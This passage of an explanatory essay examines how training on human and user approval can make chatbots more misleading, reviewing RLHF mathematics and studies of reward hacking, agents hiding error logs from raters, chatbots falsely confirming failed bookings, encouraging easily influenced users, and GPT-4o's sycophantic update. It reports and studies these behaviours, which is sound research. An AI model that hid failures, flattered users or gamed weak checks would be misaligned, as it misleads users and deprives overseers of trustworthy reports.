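Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.2 and q is 0.7. Of every 100 people, 20 see the error and vote for the correct answer. Of the other 80, 56 vote for the boiling-water recipe and 24 vote for the correct answer, perhaps because it is short. The correct answer gets 44% of the votes.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits these votes perfectly will score the correct answer lower than the wrong one by ln(0.56/0.44), which is about 0.24, or 42 Elo points. The gap comes from the votes themselves, most of which went to the wrong answer.

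Which answer wins depends on d, the share of raters who see the error. With q at 0.7, the correct answer wins once d passes about 29%. In general the threshold is 1 − 1/(2q), so it is 17% if the polish is less persuasive (q = 0.6) and 44% if it is more persuasive (q = 0.9). The experiments on planted and natural errors found detection rates from about 15% to about 61%. They measured different things, but the range is wide enough that votes could favour the correct answer on some subjects and the wrong one on others.

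If people who miss the error are equally likely to choose either answer (q = 0.5), the correct answer wins as long as anyone notices the error. With 20% of people still noticing it (d = 0.2), the correct answer gets 60% of the votes. Missed errors then weaken the signal in favor of the correct answer but don't reverse it.

The formula overstates how reliably raters reject errors, because some people who see an error will forgive it. If one in ten people who saw the error still chose the polished answer, the turning point at q = 0.7 would rise from 29% to 33%. The formula also leaves out people who wrongly think the correct answer contains an error.

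Developers usually collect only a few votes on each of many pairs of answers, and the reward model learns which features of the text predict the votes across all of them. If tidy steps and a confident tone predict votes well, the model will give higher scores to answers with those features, even on subjects no rater saw. Truth can also predict votes, because raters mostly vote for the correct answer on subjects they know. The reward model is itself a language model, so it may have learned about subjects such as botulism from other text. Experiments are needed to determine how far it also gives true statements higher scores on subjects that raters don't know.

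### Random mistakes and shared ones

More votes work well against random mistakes. If 101 people vote on the beans and each has a 60% chance of being right, as when q is 0.5, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

The mathematics goes back to a theorem about majority decisions that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

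When each voter's chance of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With q at 0.7, a single rater is right about the beans 44% of the time. A majority of 11 is right 34% of the time, a majority of 101 about 11%, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.01%. A developer who collects thousands of votes would be almost certain to get the wrong answer, though one with very few might get the right one by luck.

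These raters can make the same mistake even if each votes alone and their votes on this pair are independent in exactly Condorcet's sense. This happens because the same layout and confident tone influence all of them, and few of them know anything that would lead them to choose the other answer.

*Jury Theorems* points out that people who are usually right may still be wrong more often than not on misleading cases. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of being right on 80 of 100 questions, but only a 44% chance on the other 20. A single rater gets about 73 right. A majority vote of 11 raters gets about 86, but a majority vote of 101 gets about 82, and larger groups approach 80 because they are almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy might be satisfied with any of these figures and not notice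 the errors on the misleading questions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same distinction to annotators who work under stress. The effects of stress average out as the dataset grows if they have no consistent direction, but a consistent bias remains after averaging and becomes part of the reward. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but doesn't measure how stress affects real annotators. Its argument about averaging still applies to any bias that annotators share, including one towards polished answers.

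Some direct evidence suggests that raters' inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harmfulness ratings. This changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only added random noise, the averages should have barely moved. The ratings concerned values, where there may be no correct answer, so they don't show how large the effect is for questions of fact.

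Mistakes can also be correlated, so that when one rater is wrong about a question, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Correlated votes therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests. Researchers have measured this best in LLM judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. At that correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller number of independent votes in its panel, about 2.0 to 2.4. Replacing people with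 a panel of models therefore does not guarantee independent mistakes.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) derives a limit on feedback of any kind. Suppose a person could want any of 1,024 equally likely things, so that identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. If the feedback carries at most 4 bits, a standard inequality from information theory implies that the model will pick wrongly at least half the time. More labels can't overcome this limit if they add no information about what the person wants. The result depends mostly on that condition, which would be hard to check for real raters, since some know things that others don't.

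### How training widens a small gap

A lean of 56 to 44 in the votes can produce a much larger one in the chatbot's answers. If the last step of RLHF strikes the best possible balance between the score and the penalty (β × distance from the starting model), the result has a simple form:

share of an answer after training ∝ share before training × e^(score / β)

Suppose the chatbot starts by giving Marta each of the two answers half the time. With β at 1, after training it gives the wrong answer 56% of the time, the same as that answer's share of the votes. With β at 0.1, a lighter penalty, it gives the wrong answer 92% of the time. The table shows how often it gives the wrong answer as the share of raters who see the error changes, keeping q at 0.7 and β at 0.1.

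| Raters who see the error | Votes for the correct answer | Correct answer's score lead | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | −0.53 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 30% | 51% | +0.04 | 60% |
| 40% | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 | 99.8% |

The process that spreads a mistake can also spread a correct answer. If 40% of raters see the error, only 58% of votes go to the correct answer, but the trained chatbot gives it 96% of the time. Raters who miss more than half the errors can still make a chatbot more accurate. But as the share of raters who see the error rises from 20% to 40%, the chatbot goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, so a developer who doesn't know that share can't tell which to expect.

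Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, across the starting model's answers, the behaviour correlates positively with the exponential term in the formula above. They apply the theorem to agreement with a user's false belief, but it covers any feature of an answer, including an error that raters miss.

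Shapira and colleagues assume in their proof that training finds the exact optimum. To trace the reward back to the raters, they also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn fully from them. Real training meets none of these assumptions, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

The starting model also matters, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never gives the wrong answer. With the 0.24 gap and β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially recommended boiling water in 1 of every 1,000 answers would end up recommending it in about 11. That is an elevenfold increase, but still far below 92%. The risk is greatest on questions where the model is unsure.

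Shapira and colleagues also tested how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and favoured the factual replies on the majority. The researchers had told the model which side to take, so its replies may differ from those a chatbot would write on its own. A reward model can also make mistakes that don't come from the raters.

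They suspect that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the question also votes on the answers, because that person may hold the relevant false belief. Chatbot users who vote are always judging answers to their own questions, while annotators often judge answers to other people's. But annotators can share common misconceptions too.

### Why the remaining errors are harder to see

Raters catch some errors and miss others, so training on their votes mainly removes the errors they catch. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 errors, 60 that raters would notice and 40 that they would not. If training removes 50 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, 50 errors remain, of which 10 are visible and 40 are hidden. The hidden share has risen from 40% to 80%.

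A user of the new chatbot encounters fewer errors. But if she notices the same kinds of error as the raters did, the share of errors she notices falls from 60% to 20%, even though she reads just as carefully. She also has less reason to be careful, because she now notices 10 errors instead of 60.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or representing which errors people can see. A lower detection rate after training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to mislead. A researcher would also need to count the errors that raters miss before and after training. If there were 40 before and 40 after, training only removed visible errors, but if the count rose to 60, training produced new hidden ones.

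Training can produce hidden errors when they score higher than correct answers. Suppose a third answer to Marta's question tells her to leave the beans in a jar of tap water on a sunny shelf. Most people see that this is wrong, and it scores 2 points below the correct answer, so it would win about 12% of votes against the correct answer. The boiling-water answer still scores 0.24 above the correct one. In this example, the chatbot starts by giving the correct answer half the time and each wrong answer a quarter of the time.

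Lighter training (β = 1) nearly eliminates the tap-water answer and reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to 41%. Harder training (β = 0.1) makes the boiling-water answer dominant and raises the share of wrong answers to 85%. A developer who measured accuracy after the lighter training would see an improvement and might reasonably decide to train harder.

On average, the two wrong answers score well below the correct one, so the average doesn't reveal the problem. In a similar result about votes, Shapira and colleagues prove that an undesirable kind of answer can win most of its comparisons and still have a lower average score if it loses a few very heavily. Under light training, the average determines which way the chatbot's behaviour shifts, but under heavy training a few very high-scoring answers can determine it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites some evidence that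 more capable systems are, at least in some settings, more likely to find behaviours that people reward by mistake.

### When raters see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far could see the whole answer. When a chatbot searches the web or runs programs, raters may see only its summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a model learns through RLHF in this situation.

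In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software on a computer, and the rater sees only the log. If the installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the agent can add a command that discards error messages. An empty log could then mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried to install the software. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers an empty log to one with an error, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and reporting them at exactly the level of rater suspicion that researchers had calculated.

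A rater's suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, a silent log normally means that a package installed correctly, but the rater suspects that the agent skipped the installation. RLHF then teaches the agent to print a long, detailed log as proof that it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model. For any way of behaving,

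how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate

When no behaviour is both truly best and best-looking to the rater, the best-looking one has less real value than the truly best one but appears to have more. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than she does the truly best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. The researchers call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent has sacrificed real value to make a good impression. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater's beliefs and doesn't imply that the agent has a motive.

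The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log for the rater to see, that she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to how good she believes each outcome to be, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues call this model of the rater optimistic, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem also applies only when the behaviour that looks best differs from the one that is best, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens.

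Marta's problem is slightly different, because she saw every word of the boiling-water recipe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to people like her, who can see everything but lack the knowledge to judge it. Its example is a mathematical proof that the rater can read but can't check. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about each feature that matters to her, such as correctness, and votes based on those beliefs. Marta's vote then means that she wants beans that are safe and easy to prepare, and believes the recipe offers both, even though it carries a risk of botulism.

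A developer who knew what Marta believed could, in principle, treat her vote as support for the safe recipe she thought she was getting. But nobody has a full description of what raters believe, and even a perfect one may not be enough, because different values can produce exactly the same votes. If every answer Marta thinks is safe also has tidy steps, the developer can't tell from her votes which of the two she cares about. Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the rater's beliefs in four small simulated cases. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

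### Pushing too hard on a reward model

A model can also go wrong when raters make no mistakes, because a reward model only approximates their judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a chatbot is optimised for a higher reward-model score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and checked its answers with the gold model.

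The small models' scores kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. For a simple method in which the chatbot writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve was

gold score = x(a − bx)

where x is the square root of the distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.1, the gold score would peak at 2.5 when x is 5, and return to its starting value when x is 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing.

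Gao and colleagues explain why random noise alone would not produce the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise of the same size, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average, but a higher score still means a better answer. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, if longer answers were better in all the pairs it learned from, it may go on rewarding length in answers that are far too long.

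The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the possible gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if the chatbot can move far enough from its starting point. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the possible gain by only about 41%. Their theory allows for noisy labels but assumes that the better answer is always more likely to win.

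Raters like Marta break that assumption. In the two experiments with a gold reward model, that model both supplied the labels and defined what counted as good, so its labels couldn't be wrong the way Marta's vote was. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and mention labellers who choose an option that only appears to match what they want. If people like Marta had supplied the labels, the gold score would have measured their approval.

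The difference matters for deciding when to stop training. If a reward model misjudges what people like, a developer can stop when fresh votes begin to go against the chatbot. In the example with two answers, the reward model is exactly right about the votes. As training continues, the chatbot gives the popular answer more often and does better in fresh votes at every stage, while its share of correct answers falls from 50% to 8%.

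## Has training on human approval made models more misleading?

Training on approval has made models more misleading in several experiments, and a similar problem has occurred at least once in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. The best-known experiment with human judges had serious faults, most of the others trained models on feedback from simulated people, and the product mainly became too flattering.

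### An experiment with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

The first task was reading comprehension. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argue for its choice. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, and puzzles had 34 tests on average.

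For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

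People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a judgement that was both correct and fully confident. These judges had more time and reason to look for errors than most people who vote on chatbot answers.

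| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

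People approved the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more correct. The false approval rate (last column) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

A false approval rate can rise simply because training has removed the errors that people notice. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each version of the experiment. With the first reward model, people approved about 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, so the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing.

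The judges could also say they were unsure, which the researchers counted as a rejection. Part of the rise may therefore come from people who moved from doubt to approval, not from people who had previously recognised the answer as wrong. But on the reading task, more people also called wrong answers correct with full confidence.

The judges were just as careful with the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier version's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading experiments and for 90% of those in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

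The judges' comments suggest why they missed more errors. Before training, the reading model often invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently and invented evidence that fitted its arguments better. One argument about academic publishing included made-up economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree.

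The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, with fewer of the small, separate functions that make a program easy to follow. The judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. For one puzzle, the model's program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its program from after training passed 26.8%. The judge found the mistake in the earlier program but missed those in the later one.

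Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the rise in the main experiment.

The researchers also tested whether a detector based on a model's internal activity could identify the wrong programs. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but this one did little better than chance on these models.

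### A reply that found faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reply on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible during training.

The code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2, the model in the experiment, could not have processed the longest passages in full, but it could have processed more than eight times as much text as it was given. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

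The model therefore usually could not work out the answer, and the reward model could not check whether it was right. The model could still earn a higher score by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model almost stopped choosing between the answers and gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

They then repeated the experiment that used a general reward model, the kind trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, in the original. (A training curve in the reply's appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%, which is even larger.)

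To test how much the passages mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and format but went back to shortening the passages and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the improvement. When they reran the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall in this test, so the older model or the original answer format must have contributed to that decline.

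The corrected experiment may make misleading arguments somewhat easier to detect than ordinary RLHF does. The reward model's instructions, given in the reply's appendix, identify which quotations in an argument really appear in the passage. Many human raters would have to search for each quotation themselves.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because human evaluators often have limited information too. They added that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table in the paper does list what the reward model received, and the list doesn't include the passage, but a reader could easily overlook this.

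This defence is partly convincing. A reward model that cannot check an argument is a reasonable stand-in for raters like Marta, who could not check the advice about beans. But it represents an extreme case in which almost no rater can see any error. The defence also doesn't explain why the model in training should lack the information it needs, when a chatbot often has the right answer.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining wrong answers are. People might miss a larger share of them and still approve fewer wrong answers overall. Before the corrected training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong. At the original study's initial false approval rate of 46.7%, people would approve about 24 of them. Afterwards, 28 were wrong, and people would approve about 20 even if the false approval rate rose to 70.2%, as it did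 in the original study.

The critics also did not rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one. The same objection applies to the other reading experiment because it had the same missing passages. The objection to the programming experiment is weaker because only about a third of the prompts exceeded the length limit and lost their endings. The model's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

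The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence. It shows that if training rewards only what people tend to check, a model can get better at passing those checks without writing more correct programs. But a developer with 34 tests for a puzzle would normally use more than the two easiest, so the experiment matters most for work without such tests.

In the reading experiment, the human judges had the full passage, yet they approved more wrong answers from a model trained against a reward model that couldn't see the passage. So a model that learns to satisfy a judge that can't check its answers may also become more convincing to people who can. But the paper's main claim was that this happens in ordinary RLHF, which the experiment does not show.

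### Customers who rate before they know

Shopping advice has a similar problem, because customers often rate it before they find out whether it was true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated online shop with three products, where customers could see at most the prices and had to ask a chatbot about the features. The researchers trained chatbots on how satisfied customers were at the end of the conversation. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated all the customers who gave this feedback.

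*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what these chatbots told customers. The title uses philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers controlled the product details, so they knew when a claim about a feature had no support.

They measured how often one of the chatbots said that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The figure rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards when the details did not mention the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the details showed that the product lacked it. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The details did not show whether the cheapest model had one, but the trained chatbot claimed that all three models did and recommended the cheapest.

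Satisfaction also rose, and the evaluator gave more than 80% of the trained chatbot's answers the top rating. This evaluator was also simulated, although parts of the paper describe the evaluators' decisions as human.

The trained chatbots also used more of other kinds of misleading language, such as paltering, which means saying something literally true that creates a false impression, often by leaving out an important fact. These increases were large in the shop but much smaller on two other sets of questions. Another language model labelled the language, and 1,200 people checked a sample of scenarios. These people barely agreed with one another about what counted as misleading, although the model matched the majority's view in 70 to 90% of cases. The figures for unsupported claims about features are more reliable, because the researchers could check those claims against the product details.

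In a separate experiment, *RLHS* had 200 real people shop with one of two chatbots. One was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after learning how their purchase turned out. The real shoppers at first rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product they had bought met their requirements, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Of the people who used the first chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the second.

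Real shoppers also gave good ratings to advice they later regretted following, which makes the simulated results more convincing. But nobody shopped with the original, untrained chatbot, so the study cannot show how much of the problem the training caused. It also used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers prepared in advance.

A model that learns to mislead shoppers may not become much more misleading in other settings. On a general set of hallucination tests, a model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, compared with 0.44 before training.

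### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Carroll, one of the critics of the reading experiment, had earlier worked on a study of training on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used four kinds of conversation, one of which closely resembles the case of a user who cannot see a factual error.

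In that case, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot received. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure. During training, the chatbot increasingly told them the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of result for raters who see only part of the work.

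The other conversations were mostly about agreement and harmful advice. In one, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. After training, the chatbot encouraged them. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward encouragement, which many real users would not do.

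Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users, while it behaved properly with the rest. It could identify them from background information in each conversation, which implied, for example, that a user was easily influenced.

Harm to so few people is easy to overlook. If 2% of conversations go wrong and a developer reads 50 at random, there is about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that all 50 are fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration either, even in some models trained entirely on feedback from users who rewarded bad behaviour.

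The researchers also tried having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead. In one conversation, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such a question is harder to recognise as a problem than a confirmation for a flight that does not exist.

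These experiments show that a chatbot can learn such behaviour from feedback that rewards it, but not how often real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real users, which would have been expensive and, for some of these conversations, ethically difficult.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

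OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, along with more recent data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

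The two accounts differ slightly on how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The first says OpenAI already used them to teach its models, while the second says the update introduced an additional reward signal based on them. OpenAI may have used the same data in a different way before, but neither account explains this.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release generally looked good, and a small group of ChatGPT users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

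By Sunday, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had made the problem clear to OpenAI. That night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

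This is the best evidence that approval from real users can help make a widely used chatbot worse. But OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from users' ratings.

The episode also provides little evidence about factual errors that users miss. OpenAI described a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. An answer can do all of this without containing a false statement, and neither account reports whether factual errors became more common.

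OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update also suggests that this was a different problem. Many people can tell when a chatbot flatters them too much, even if some enjoy it. If the update had instead made ChatGPT give more people Marta's boiling-water recipe, in the same tone as before, few would have known anything was wrong, and OpenAI might never have learned of the problem from users' complaints.

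### More persuasive and less accurate

The strongest evidence from real people on both persuasion and factual accuracy comes from political conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with language models, most of which had instructions to change participants' minds about a political issue. People reported their opinions before and after each conversation. A language model with web search then checked 466,769 of the claims the models had made. On a sample of claims, its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

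The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. With two openly available models, this method moved people's opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

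This experiment did not test approval, because the reward was a change of opinion. Someone can change their mind without liking the answer, or the reverse. But as in RLHF, the reward depended on how people reacted and not on whether the claims were true.

Accuracy probably fell as a side effect. The most persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, and those that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of information rather than to the falsehoods in it, much as Search Arena voters favored answers with more citations whether or not the citations supported the claims.

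Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive of the earlier conversations had a different result. It increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and made no reliable difference to persuasion. Training a model on what has persuaded people therefore does not always make it less accurate.

The study also found a much larger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The version from March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently but had not published the details, so the drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to human feedback.

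### Annotators compared with users

The evidence that annotators' feedback makes models more misleading in ordinary training is weak. The experiment that tested this most directly used a reward model that had no access to the passage. The programming experiment avoided that fault, but its reward came from two tests that imitated human checking, not from annotators' ratings. The second reading experiment used votes from Chatbot Arena, which are user feedback, though the people who later judged the answers were paid. When the critics corrected that experiment, training made the model much more accurate.

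The case against user feedback is stronger, because a real product became more sycophantic after its developer gave users' ratings a larger role. Simulations have also shown that such ratings can reward false claims about bookings and products. But the evidence that user feedback makes factual errors harder to notice is still indirect, because the real product's problem was sycophancy and the simulations' results depended on how researchers designed the users.

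User feedback is probably easier to exploit than annotator feedback, because a user's messages can reveal what that person believes and wants to hear. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model are an exception, because their messages can reveal the same things a user's do.

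This difference matters less for factual errors that most people would miss, such as the one in Marta's recipe, because most annotators would miss them too.

A better comparison would be to train two copies of the same model, one on annotators' judgements and the other on feedback from real users. Both would need access to the information required to answer correctly. Experts would then count the factual errors in each copy's answers, and other people would try to find those errors. Wen and colleagues came closest to making these measurements, recording how often answers were correct and how often people caught the wrong ones. OpenAI had feedback from real users but published neither figure.

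## When does user feedback still carry information about errors?

A complaint can reveal an error only if the user notices that something went wrong and reports it. A programmer whose code crashes will often do both, but Marta did not know anything was wrong with her recipe. Researchers disagree about how much developers can learn from users' complaints, partly because they measured it differently.

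### Two studies of complaints

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations, one from Chatbot Arena and the other called WildChat. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Some users in the two collections said an answer was wrong, with or without correcting it, and others rephrased their request or asked for more detail, but praise was rare.

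GPT-4o-mini wrote two new versions of each answer that had drawn a complaint, one after reading the complaint and one from the original question alone. A reward model then compared the two versions of the Chatbot Arena answers. It preferred the version based on the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and only 19% of the time when it wasn't. The 19% is unsurprising, because if a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on one axis, a reward model given only the first request has no basis for rewarding the label.

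Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the new answers. On MT-bench, whose questions are fairly short, using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, using the complaints lowered the score in all four. One explanation they suggest is that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows detailed instructions less closely.

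Some of the noise came from the search for feedback rather than from the users. GPT-4o-mini did this search, and in a test on conversations labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback. About 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers also found that users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused, so a developer who trained on praise could make that behaviour more common.

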